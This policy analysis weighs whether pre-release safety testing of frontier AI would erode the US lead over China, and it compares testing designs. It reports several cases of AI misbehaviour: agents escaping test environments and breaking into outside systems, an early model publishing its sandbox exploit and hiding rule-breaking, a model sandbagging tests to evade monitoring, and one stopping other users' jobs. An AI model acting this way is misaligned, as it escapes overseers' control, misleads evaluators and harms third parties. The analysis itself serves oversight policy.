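A country can have the best model and still get less out of AI than its rival. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want AI mainly to improve manufacturing, health care and other sectors, rather than to reach general human-level intelligence. He also said that China's best models lagged by several months or more, so by his account China could achieve its main aim without leading at the frontier.

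China may already be ahead in some respects on adoption, which doesn't depend on being first to a given benchmark score. Its models handle more than half the tokens on OpenRouter, and the House Homeland Security Committee found that they are widely used across the American economy, though often hard to track. China also installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, according to Stanford figures reported in The Next Web. *Two Loops* (2026), from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, argues that China's open AI strategy reinforces its industrial dominance.

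There is little public evidence on military use. *Red Lines*, a report by the Center for a New American Security that the Chinese site Huxiu published in translation, puts Chinese models three to 12 months behind American ones. It says they are good enough to support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but that energy use and slow responses have prevented wide deployment. If that is right, a lead of a few months may matter less to an army than whether a model can run on equipment in the field.

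Measures of research and investment favor different countries. China files 69.7% of the world's AI patents and produces 23.2% of its AI publications, by Stanford's count, while private AI investment is 23 times as large in the United States as in China. Patents and papers are poor predictors of who will make the next breakthrough, and private investment figures exclude much of the Chinese state's spending.

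### Other countries

No developer outside the United States and China appears to be close. Britain has the best claim to be an exception, since Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's models under both the United States and the United Kingdom, but Google owns the company. The French company Mistral's Medium 3 scored 134.9 on Epoch AI's index in May 2025, slightly below OpenAI's o1-mini, released eight months earlier. OpenAI's o3 had already scored about 147. Mistral Large 4 later passed none of Surge AI's tax tasks, though K3 also passed none. scaling01 thinks Europe has the money and talent to compete but has shown no serious interest in doing so.

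### How precise is the lead?

Four to nine months is a reasonable range for the American lead at the end of 2026 when judging the effect of a testing delay. The lower end is close to the smaller estimates from Epoch AI's index and from AISI. The upper end allows for Ahmed's warning and for unreleased American models. The range leaves out the estimates of one to three months from Artificial Analysis's index because that index gives so much weight to the kinds of task K3 does best.

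This range is five months wide, or about 22 weeks, five to 11 times the length of a two-to-four-week delay. Real changes in the lead during 2026 explain only part of the width, because the estimates for K3 alone, all from July, run from 1.2 to 6.1 months. A delay of a few weeks could still shorten the lead, but the indexes are too imprecise to detect a change that small.

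## Would a delay of weeks change who leads?

A delay of a few weeks may be too small to show up in any index, but it could still change who leads if delays add up from one model to the next. Whether they add up depends mostly on what a developer's researchers do during testing. The lead shrinks only once if they carry on with the next model, but it shrinks with every release if they have to wait.

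### Thirty days, once or every time

Suppose the best American developer plans a new model every 120 days, and a Chinese developer matches each one 180 days after its planned release. A six-month lead is at the low end of what David Sacks claimed in June. He said then that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and could lose that through overregulation, according to Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. A new law now adds 30 days to every American release and nothing to Chinese ones. (Thirty days is pessimistic. GPT-5.6 waited 13, and a test that overlaps with the developer's own preparations may add none.)

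| American model | Planned release | Release delay only | Lead | Development delay too | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | Day 120 | Day 150 | 150 days | Day 150 | 150 days |
| 2nd | Day 240 | Day 270 | 150 days | Day 300 | 120 days |
| 3rd | Day 360 | Day 390 | 150 days | Day 450 | 90 days |
| 6th | Day 720 | Day 750 | 150 days | Day 900 | None |

If the law delays only the release, every American model comes out 30 days late, but they still come out 120 days apart. The lead falls from six months to five and stays there. If researchers can't start the next model until the previous one is out, the 120-day cycle becomes 150 days, and the Chinese developer catches up after about two and a half years.

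The progress that the leader loses each year to a development delay is

365 × d/(c + d) days,

where c is the normal length of a cycle and d is the number of days for which work stops. With a cycle of 120 days and a stop of 30, the loss is 73 days a year. A 13-day stop would cost about 36.

Real cases would fall in between. Large developers work on several models at once and could keep working on the others while one is reviewed. If researchers could do nine tenths of their normal work during a 30-day review, d would be three days and the loss about nine days a year. At that rate, a six-month lead would last about 20 years.

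### What would make researchers wait?

The effect of a delay depends mostly on whether the developer can use the model internally during the review. Anthropic's staff used an early version of Mythos for 105 days before the public got a comparable model, and by August the company had a stronger one that it didn't plan to release. So a long wait for the public need not stop research. Some proposals would stop it, at least for a while. The draft SAFE AI Act would have evaluators test models before the developer's own staff used them, and the White House's August framework reportedly limits employees' access to a model during its review. Amodei wants a slowdown, but he describes it as taking enough time to make models safe and letting outside evaluators confirm it, not as halting training.

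Revenue matters too, because it pays for computing power. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast. These estimates imply that research speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power.

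If a new model adds 10% to revenue, as assumed earlier, a developer that goes without the extra 10% for 30 days in every 120 has about 2.5% less to spend. If it cut its computing by the same proportion, its research would slow by about 1.25%, or five days a year. If its revenue grew all year as fast as OpenAI's did in July and August, and new models caused all of that growth, the loss would be about four weeks. Both figures are probably too high, because developers also buy computing with investors' money, which a month's review wouldn't cut off.

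The value of user data is harder to measure. Conversations and coding sessions show a developer where its model fails, and the developer may train its next model on some of them. During a review, it still gets this data from its older models and from any partners with early access. It misses only the data other users would have generated with the new model, which is most valuable when that model can do something its predecessors couldn't.

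### Would Chinese developers wait as well?

The table assumes that they wouldn't, because an American testing law couldn't slow a Chinese company's research in Beijing.

An agreement with Beijing could restrain China as well. IFP recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to draft joint guidelines on rapid growth in capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying compliance. Hal Brands, in AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), argues that an American slowdown has to come with serious efforts to secure Chinese restraint. Salib, in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), expects Beijing to reject any deal that leaves China permanently in second place, and thinks the United States must be prepared to use threats to bring about a mutual one.

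The need to agree on who should be ahead is a smaller obstacle to testing than to a slowdown. Even without such an agreement, two countries can each test whether their own models help with biological weapons.

On CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin calls it "complete BS" that China would race on if America slowed down. Some evidence supports him. When Washington allowed limited exports of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing discouraged Chinese developers from buying it, to push demand towards Chinese chips. Lawfare takes this as a sign that China isn't in an all-out sprint, because a country that put having the best models first would have taken the better chip. But Beijing may have been preparing for a longer race in which it couldn't rely on American suppliers. Chinese officials have also called for more international oversight of AI, though Chinese state media dismissed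 Amodei's plan as containment. The United States would be unwise to count on China matching a delay without an agreement.

### Following the American pace

A delay in the United States could also slow Chinese developers, even without an agreement, if they depend on American models. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026), written after the release of Kimi K3, discusses this dependence.

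Much of the argument is about distillation. A developer sends prompts to a stronger model, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Learning from these worked examples takes far less computing power than discovering the solutions by trial and error. It may not take many examples. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained small open models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples, mostly generated with its own reasoning model, R1, and the small models became much better at mathematics and programming.

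In that case, DeepSeek was distilling its own model. The same month, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models too. DeepSeek later denied doing so deliberately, but acknowledged that its training data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. In December, Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that Chinese developers large and small used distillation. In February 2026, according to TokenFeed, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is 20 times the number of examples DeepSeek had used on the small models, though the total covers three companies and many of the exchanges may have been useless for training. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused. The figures make large-scale copying plausible, but they don't show how much it improved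 the Chinese models.

Developers can also copy methods without access to the model. OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. The release still showed competitors that training a model to reason at length was worth the effort. DeepSeek released R1 about four months later and published its method in detail, so American developers could learn from it.

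ChinaTechNews' *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) describes a September 2026 analysis that compares the United States to a speedboat pulling China on water skis, so that if the boat slows down, the skier does too. The article also cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who attributes China's reliance on distillation to a shortage of computing power, of which China has about a tenth as much as the United States.

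The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a skier glides closer to the boat when it slows. A developer that could only copy would never overtake American developers, but it could draw level if they stopped for long enough. Still, the comparison suggests that an American delay would narrow the lead over China by less than the full length of the delay.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Let s be the share of Chinese progress that has to wait for American models to come out. A release delay of d days then shortens the lead by

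(1 − s) × d.

If s is zero, a 30-day delay shortens the lead by the full 30 days. If s is one half, Chinese developers fall 15 days behind their own schedule, so the lead shrinks by only 15 days. If s is one, meaning they depend entirely on American releases, the lead doesn't shrink at all. The same factor applies to the development delay, so with s at one half, the lead shrinks by about 37 days a year instead of 73.

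Nobody knows whether a delay of weeks would change who leads. tilmanr and Schaeffer divide Chinese capabilities into those that rest on China's own chips, talent and data and those derived from the United States. The second group comes from distillation, smuggled chips, purchased training environments, espionage and the help that American models give Chinese researchers. Some of these sources don't depend on a model's release. Chinese developers can use smuggled chips while an American model is under review, and a spy inside a company doesn't need the model to be public.

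### The case that China can advance alone

Chhabra told the Senate that China "meaningfully lags only on compute" and was investing heavily in energy, talent and chips. If so, distillation may be a way to save scarce computing power, and China could manage without it if it had more chips. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) says Chinese policymakers have an incentive to build a fully self-reliant chip industry and to get more out of each chip. Chan describes efficiency as one of several AI races that China is running at once.

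Chinese developers' results suggest that they do more than copy American models. Kimi K3 ranked above Fable 5 in a comparison of web-page code, which a mere imitation probably would not have done. DeepSeek's detailed account of how it trained R1 is also hard to reconcile with the idea that it only collected other models' answers. But K3 did much worse in hacking and advanced mathematics. Some of its ability could come from its developer's own work and some from copying, and benchmark scores can't show how much comes from each.

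If Washington managed to stop Chinese labs from distilling American models, Chinese progress would slow and depend less on American release dates. The United States would then lose more of its lead by delaying a release, though its lead would be longer to begin with. Blocking distillation may also be awkward to justify. Klaassen (2026) notes in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* that Washington defends American companies' training on the world's writing as fair use but calls Chinese training on American outputs a malicious attack.

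The most sensible assumption is that s is between zero and one and will fall if China gets more computing power. The full 30 or 73 days is therefore an upper limit for the rest of the comparison.

### AI that speeds up AI research

A month's delay may matter more if AI is doing the research. A developer with a slightly better model could use it to build the next one faster, increasing its advantage. Amodei writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly for this reason. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, agree that there is empirical evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but consider its consequences less clear.

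Shorter development cycles hardly change the effect of a pure release delay, because the developer's own researchers have the new model from the first day. They make a development delay much worse. If a cycle lasts 120 days, a 30-day stop in every cycle takes away a fifth of a year's progress. If AI shortened the cycle to 30 days, the same stop would take away half. A rule written for the development cycles of 2026 could therefore slow progress much more within a few years, even if its wording stayed the same.

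Amodei worries about what happens inside AI companies, where they use AI to help build its successors. A law that exempted internal use would protect the US lead but do little about that danger.

If Parrack's estimate is right, the United States also starts with faster research. Losing a fifth of its time would reduce the American developer's speed from 1.9 times the Chinese developer's to about 1.5 times, so its lead would still grow. But at 1.9 times the speed, the lead should have grown by many months since 2024, and by most measures it shrank. Either copying made up the difference, which would strengthen the follower argument, or computing power increases research speed less than Parrack thinks, which would make a development delay more dangerous than his figures suggest.

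### Customers abroad

Countries outside the United States and China have not yet settled on whose AI to use, and the first supplier to reach them might keep them as customers. JPMorganChase describes the United States as betting on frontier capability and China as betting on adoption, scale and building AI into physical systems. If China's bet is right, American companies might not win back customers who adopt a Chinese product during a 30-day delay.

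The usage figures from 2026 show little customer loyalty. Developers on OpenRouter moved to cheaper models, and Anthropic's share of spending on Vercel recovered after Fable 5 returned. But these services make switching unusually easy, so one would expect their users to be less loyal than most. Switching would be much harder for a ministry that has trained its staff on one system, or a telephone company that has built one into its network.

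But those buyers also take a long time to choose, and a government that spends a year on a data-centre contract will rarely base its choice on whether a model came out in June or July. Price, financing and the freedom to run a model on its own machines probably matter more, and a shorter review would change none of them. A sudden cut-off like the order against Fable 5 is a greater risk for American sellers than a delay of weeks.

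### Advantages that last only days

Some military and cyber advantages are brief. If a model finds an unknown flaw in widely used software, the model's owner can exploit or repair it before somebody else finds it, perhaps the following week. A few days can then decide who is attacked and who is protected.

The United States need not lose those days to a review before public release. The government and selected defenders can use the model while the public waits, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos. Holding back the public version can help defenders, since attackers also have to wait. The danger is a review that also keeps defenders from using the model, as the June order did for two weeks.

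In tests in the summer of 2026, Chinese models were well behind American ones in hacking, with GLM-5.2 trailing by at least four months. While the gap is that large, a 30-day American wait is unlikely to let a Chinese developer reach a new ability first. If the gap fell to a few weeks, the argument that a delay could lose the United States its lead would become serious, especially if the delay held up development.

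### Chips, theft and failed training runs

Computing power affects the lead much more than a release delay does. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage in computing with a lead of one to two years. The measured lead is only four to nine months, perhaps because Chinese developers copy American models and use their chips more efficiently. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that American companies' greater access to capital and computing gives them an advantage whatever rules emerge.

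Export controls are partly an attempt to preserve that advantage. Under the square-root relation, a Chinese developer that doubled its computing power would do research about 41% faster, gaining some 150 days of progress a year, twice what the development delay would take away. A government that refused a two-week test to protect its lead, yet sold China large numbers of advanced chips, would have its priorities backwards. Anthropic, which supports the controls, has said that America's task is largely to avoid squandering the advantage. In the more favourable of its two scenarios for 2028, as TokenFeed summarises them, Washington closes the loopholes in the controls and legislates against distillation, and the United States leads by 12 to 24 months.

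Theft could erase the lead much faster. Someone who copies a model's weights gets the model without having to train it, although running it at scale still takes chips. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) describes how the security start-up Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employees' accounts. Access to accounts does not necessarily give access to the weights, but a state would have far more people and patience than a start-up. Parrack cites a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND to argue that developers are not on course to keep such an attacker out, and calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if a rival can take it overnight. Outside testing could add to this risk if evaluators held copies of the weights, which is a reason to have them work on the developer's own systems.

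Developers also face delays that regulators don't cause. Parrack reports that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

| Influence | Rough effect on the American lead |
|---|---|
| 30-day release delay | Up to 30 days shorter, once |
| 30-day development delay in every 120-day cycle | Up to 73 days shorter each year |
| Chinese developer doubles its computing power | About 150 days shorter each year |
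| Tenfold American advantage in computing power | One to two years longer in total (Astral Codex Ten) |
| Theft of the best model's weights | Up to the whole lead, or four to nine months |
| Failed runs, pauses and a cancelled release at OpenAI | Weeks to months for one developer (Parrack) |

A release delay is still a disadvantage, even though other influences are larger. A country can protect its chips and its weights and still prefer to keep the 30 days. But it is hard to argue from the table that a release delay would decide the race. A development delay, however, is comparable to the other large influences, and lawmakers would have to take it as seriously.

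### Would an accident cost more time than testing?

Supporters of testing reply that recklessness also slows AI development. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls the belief that dismantling oversight brings security through dominance in AI the "Regulation Sacrifice", and argues that national security calls for stronger regulation. Parrack compares AI development to a long race, in which a runner who sets a steady pace may finish ahead of one who sprints.

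OpenAI's incidents over the summer give this some support. Its agents escaped their test environments, broke into Hugging Face and got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. The company has since notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. Suppose an accident like these stops a developer's research for 60 days. A test that held up research for 13 days per model would then have to prevent one such accident in about every five releases to save time overall. If the test delayed only the release and not the research, preventing a single accident would leave the developer's research ahead.

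A test before release probably would not have prevented these accidents. The agents escaped while OpenAI was still working with them internally, so a check at the end would have come too late. Some of the break-ins by other companies' models happened during safety tests. The record therefore supports monitoring how developers use models internally more than it supports testing each model just before launch. It also makes the setback to the country look larger than it was, because Anthropic and Google could continue while OpenAI paused, and the national lead depends on whichever developer is ahead.

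A worse accident could stop all American developers. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. No accident so far has come close to that. If one did, Congress or the president might halt American development for far longer than any test takes, and Chinese developers wouldn't have to stop. In aviation, for example, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months after two crashes killed 346 people. The agency had certified the plane in 2017, so passing a government review doesn't rule out a long halt after an accident.

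## Which ways of testing delay release least?

A test delays a launch only if part of it has to happen after the developer would otherwise be ready to release. Running the slow studies on earlier versions of a model, while training continues, avoids most of the delay. In the example below, it cuts the added delay from 43 days to none. Examining the developer instead of each model removes the delay completely, but it can miss what is new about a particular model.

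### Testing earlier versions

Developers save copies of a model, called snapshots or checkpoints, at many points in training. Testers can run slow studies on one of these copies while training continues, so the studies don't delay development. Only a short set of tests, to confirm that the results still hold, has to wait for the final version.

The final version of a model may differ from the one testers studied. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes a test in which a simulated user asked an earlier version to break out of a secured computer and send the researcher a message. The model did so, then posted details of its exploit on several obscure public websites without being asked. In rare cases, earlier versions also tried to hide that they had broken rules. Anthropic adjusted the training and found no clear case of this in the final version.

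Results from those early versions would have overstated how badly the final model behaves. That error can delay a release unnecessarily, but it doesn't let a dangerous model through. A dangerous ability that appears late in training is a worse problem, because the early study would understate the risk. The confirmation should therefore test mainly for new abilities.

Early company policies included testing during training, as well as before and after release, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects dates from system cards and testers' reports. METR received its first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before the launch. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, examined two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 between 2 and 9 April 2026.

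Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes tests on both an earlier snapshot and the final version. Outside experts in biology and chemistry generally used the earlier snapshot, without the usual safeguards against harmful requests. Automated tests of whether the model could help design novel biological weapons used the final version. Anthropic calls the earlier snapshot "representative", and a regulator could check that claim by running the same quick tests on both.

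### A schedule for one model

Suppose a biology study takes six weeks, cyber tests take two weeks, and confirmation takes one week. Testers are available immediately, and the developer needs 20 days for its own preparations once it has the final version.

| Plan | Testing after the final version exists | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, then cyber, then confirmation | 63 days | 43 days |
| Biology and cyber at the same time, then confirmation | 49 days | 29 days |
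| Biology and cyber on an earlier version, then confirmation | 7 days | None |
| Same, but confirmation finds a large change and the biology study starts again | 49 days | 29 days |

A developer that had made no preparations of its own would wait 63 days under the slowest plan and seven days under the fastest. If one model in five needed a second biology study, early testing would add about six days on average, far less than 43 days.

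The early plan needs a version of the model at least six weeks before the final one, or eight weeks if the same team does the biology and cyber tests one after the other. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview exactly six weeks before the company announced it, so a six-week study could just have fit. A study of GPT-5 that began when METR first received a version of the model would have ended two weeks after the launch.

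According to miclchen, Apollo Research received its first snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6 only 12 days before launch. That was too late for the further experiments it wanted, and it gave no formal assessment. A law that relies on early testing would therefore need to set a deadline for developers to hand over the first snapshot.

### Testing only what changed

A model that differs little from its predecessor doesn't need every test again. Testers can examine one model fully and then check only what has changed in its successors. This shortens testing for most releases and frees the testers sooner for the next model.

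But small changes can add up. Suppose a rule requires a full test when a model's score rises by five points, and each new model scores four points higher than the one before. If testers compare each model only with its predecessor, the rule never requires a full test, even after six releases have raised the score by 24 points. If they compare it with the last fully tested model, the second release needs a full test.

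Testers also need to make the comparison separately for each danger. According to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Mythos 5 was only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. But Anthropic found it much harder than with earlier models to judge whether Mythos 5 had crossed the company's threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons. A rule based only on hacking ability might have exempted Mythos 5 from biology tests it needed.

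A reasonable rule would require a full test when a model clearly outperforms the last fully tested one in any dangerous field, or when the developer trains it in a new way or gives it new kinds of tools. It could also require one every six months regardless, in case the quick comparisons have missed something.

Anthropic already does something similar. Its periodic risk reports cover all its models, and each new model's system card explains what that model changes. The company may omit slow studies, such as uplift trials, for models that do not advance the frontier. The biology experts who tested both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 rated the newer model the same or lower, so repeating all the tests would probably have revealed little. However, Anthropic decides for itself when a model is different enough to need more testing.

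### Slow tests only above a threshold

Under a capability trigger, every model takes a quick screening test, and only those that score above a threshold go on to slower tests. This removes most of the testing time for weaker models and shortens the queue for the rest. In the earlier example with three teams and 30-day tests, halving the number of models cut the average wait from 13 days to one.

A model that underperforms in screening could escape further tests. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when pushed to evade monitoring, could deliberately do badly in tests without being detected. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) warns that a law triggered by dangerous properties would also give companies a reason not to investigate whether their models have them. Having an outside tester run the screening would remove much of that second problem.

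A threshold based on the computing power used in training avoids the screening test but can miss a small but capable model. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite OpenAI's o1-mini, which outperformed many frontier models at coding in 2024 even though it almost certainly fell below the usual threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

The classified hacking test in the voluntary order of June 2026 is a capability trigger with a secret threshold. Anthropic publishes some of its own thresholds. It considers a score above 0.80 notable on two long virology tasks, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. A law with thresholds like these would send most new flagship models to the slow tests. It would save time mainly for cheaper variants and for developers behind the frontier, which matter least to the American lead.

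### Permanent access for testers

Testers lose time before a test begins if they have to negotiate a contract, obtain accounts and set up secure computers. Testers with standing access have already done this and can start as soon as a snapshot exists. Standing access removes delays caused by preparation, but not those caused by a shortage of testers. It also makes early testing much easier.

Secure equipment matters most for classified work. Rasser proposes that a government agency host its own classified computers and borrow staff from the National Security Agency and the national laboratories. Testers with standing access who spend years inside a company may become reluctant to criticise it, especially if the company can end their access.

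Testers can lose access to a developer's models. The UK AI Security Institute used to receive Anthropic's models at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and internal security information. But Anthropic left it out of pre-release testing for Mythos 5.1, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The institute could still find problems later, but not in time for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch. A legal right of access would prevent such exclusions, at least for the government's own testers.

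CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI provide another form of standing access. METR's staff inside Anthropic have deeper access, but six people can't do the same at every company.

### Automated tests throughout training

Programs can run question sets, cyber challenges and simulated scenarios on every new snapshot of the model. The developer then has a record of how the model's abilities have grown, and gets results for the final version within hours or days. This removes most of the testing time for anything a program can score, and shortens the confirmation in the schedule above.

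Some automated tests are quite demanding. In one that Anthropic uses, a model gets data on RNA sequences and two hours of computing time to predict how other sequences will perform and design better ones. Mythos 5.1 made eight attempts and matched the best of 57 human test-takers, all from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. The sequences were unpublished, so the model couldn't have learned the answers in training.

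The main weakness is that a program tests only for what someone has thought of. Anthropic regularly ran automated checks on Mythos Preview's behaviour during training, but these were poor at imitating long sessions on computers connected to a network. The worst behaviour occurred in those sessions, so the checks gave little idea of how serious it could be. Tests also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test, so that test can't show whether the next model is better. A developer who sees the same scores every week may also unintentionally choose the training changes that improve them. Keeping some tests secret from the training team would help.

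Automated checks can continue after release. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's external work that involves tools for signs of misalignment, using a system like its internal one. It says the monitoring takes significant computing power. Such monitoring can catch problems that testers did not anticipate, but only once the model is in use.

### Releasing in stages

A developer can give a model to selected users after the quick tests and to the public after the slower studies. The studies take as long as before, but fewer people have to wait for them. If the developer in the schedule ran all its tests in sequence, starting with the cyber tests, selected partners could have the model on day 20, as planned, while the public waited until day 63.

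The first users then take on whatever risk the unfinished studies might have revealed. Anthropic urged the partners who received Mythos Preview not to use it where reckless actions could cause harm that is hard to reverse. The model's mistakes could also affect outsiders, who have no say in whether a partner uses it. A small group may also use a model in too few ways to reveal its faults. Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that developers need data from large-scale public use to improve their safeguards.

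This design doesn't suit open-weight models, because releasing in stages means holding back the weights at first, as the forum post *Staged release* points out.

Besides Mythos Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra were also released in stages. GPT-5.6 went to about 20 companies before the public. The Next Web (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, went first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying ChatGPT users within days. A few days is long enough to catch technical faults and some obvious misuse, but far too short for a six-week biology study.

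### Examining the developer instead of each model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies rather than models. In their example, a law would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year developing general-purpose AI. The law could address how the company tests its models, uses them internally, guards its secrets and protects itself against sabotage by employees. The company might have to report regularly on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it has found, and sooner if it made a decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm.

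A law that only requires companies to report doesn't delay any launch. It also doesn't have to define a "new model". Developers constantly retrain, combine and add tools to existing models, so a law that required a test after every small change would be unworkable. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks, where a failure in the company's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. A drug, by contrast, doesn't usually become riskier after it leaves the factory.

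They leave open how strict the rules should be and say they may disagree with each other about it. The options they list range from disclosure to the constant inspections and operating licences that nuclear power plants face. The strictest options could delay a launch more than a model test would.

Periodic company examinations can miss a danger that appears in a model between reports, or a smaller company that develops a dangerous model cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier if dangerous abilities spread widely. They are less worried that a large company would split itself up to stay below the $1 billion threshold, because courts can deal with this and only a few companies would be candidates. For cyberattacks and biological threats, combining company examinations with short model tests therefore looks safer than examinations alone.

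METR's assessments of four companies come closest to a trial of this design, and no company held a launch for them. In his June 2026 essay, Ball developed the idea into a system of private auditors licensed by the government, perhaps using AI to audit companies continuously. The auditors would start by checking whether developers follow their own safety plans. Ball concedes that it is fair to object to checking companies against rules they wrote themselves, but thinks nobody else yet knows how to write better ones. He was about to join OpenAI, which would be one of the audited companies.

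Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, warns that private testing firms could repeat the failure of the rating agencies before the financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their securities and many bad securities got top grades. He would prefer something closer to Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing organisation with independent standards. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would put independent examiners inside AI companies, as regulators do at large banks and nuclear plants. The government would define the hazards and the safeguards each level requires.

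### A short trial before launch

In May, a month before Trump's order, *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) proposed that companies voluntarily give CAISI any model with important new abilities for testing two or three weeks before general release. If a developer already needed 20 days to prepare for release, a two-week testing period would add no delay and a three-week period would add one day.

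The period would also give defenders a head start. If CAISI found that a model could threaten important computer systems, it would tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect those systems. CISA's director could then use an existing emergency fund to help local governments, companies and others find weaknesses and protect their networks. The director would first have to judge that a specific significant incident was likely to occur "imminently", which may be difficult before any attack has happened.

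Ball and Frazier doubt that the president could legally force companies to take part. They expect companies to volunteer to avoid blame if a model they had kept from CAISI led to attacks, for instance on election systems just before a vote. They also think cooperation is the best way for companies to avoid a mandatory scheme. That incentive is weakest for a company that expects a bad result. Three weeks is enough for most cyber tests but only half of the biology study, so testers would need an earlier version of the model for the rest.

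### A review agency with graduated remedies

Rasser wants Congress to create a permanent agency, with CAISI as its technical core. It would review frontier models for 30 days before release, have third parties validate the findings and publish a written version. He expects the review to run largely in parallel with the company's own attacks on its safeguards. If the company needed 20 days to prepare the final version for release, a review that began at the same time would add ten days, and one that began ten days earlier on a snapshot would add none.

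The agency would also have a range of responses between approving a model and taking it off the market.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A repair and monitoring |
| Moderate help for people who want to misuse the model | Release on conditions, narrower access and more detailed records of use |
| A high-risk ability behind safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and required repairs |
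| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order and a classified review |

This would reduce the delay from fixing faults, which the formula for added delay leaves out. A company could repair a minor fault while its customers kept using the model. If Anthropic was right about how little Amazon's technique added, the Fable 5 case would probably have fallen in the lowest category, and Anthropic wouldn't have had to shut the model down for 18 days.

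For an urgent threat, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim before it could order temporary measures. Rasser thinks that is enough because the agency would already have results from the earlier review and would only need to check one specific claim. It would then have 30 days to issue a written decision. The government would have the burden of proof, and an order would lapse if the agency missed its deadline.

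Rasser would fund the agency with around $100 million a year of public money because he fears industry fees would give companies influence over it. The drug industry's negotiations with the FDA suggest his concern is reasonable.

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) proposes a similar division of work. CAISI would review models, and the export-control office could restrict them only on the basis of a written CAISI finding. Emergency orders would expire after 30 days unless the government had new evidence. The paper also warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if doing so can lead to restrictions. This would be less of a problem for test results under Rasser's scheme, because review would be compulsory, but companies could still withhold faults they found themselves.

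### Risk to early users and inside the company

Critics can object that some of these designs speed up a launch by moving the risk elsewhere. Staged release clearly does this, because partners use a model before the slow studies have finished. With early testing, the company's own staff may already be using a snapshot during the six weeks biologists spend studying it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that tests before public release do not catch a model that misbehaves during training or internal use.

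Anthropic, for example, was concerned enough about Mythos Preview to hold a 24-hour review, its first of this kind, before letting staff use an early version widely. The version passed. Anthropic later recorded a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with early versions. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single test job, and it stopped similar jobs belonging to every user, despite warnings to be careful. Anthropic admits it did not know how much risk these versions posed when it first used them.

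The objection is weaker against early testing than against staged release, because staff can use an untested model just as easily if all the tests come after training, and early testing may reveal the danger sooner. Checking a model before internal use as well would solve the problem, but it would delay development. If a developer produces a new model every 120 days, stopping research for a one-day check of each model would lose about three days of progress a year. A two-week check would lose about 38 days, and waiting for the full biology study would lose about 95.

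Lorica considers it practical, at least in principle, to require tests before a company uses a model to build its successor. He is less convinced by proposals to make companies release a model publicly for three to nine months before using it this way. Public use may not reveal what the model would do with access to the company's research tools and training systems, and the public would bear the risk in the meantime.
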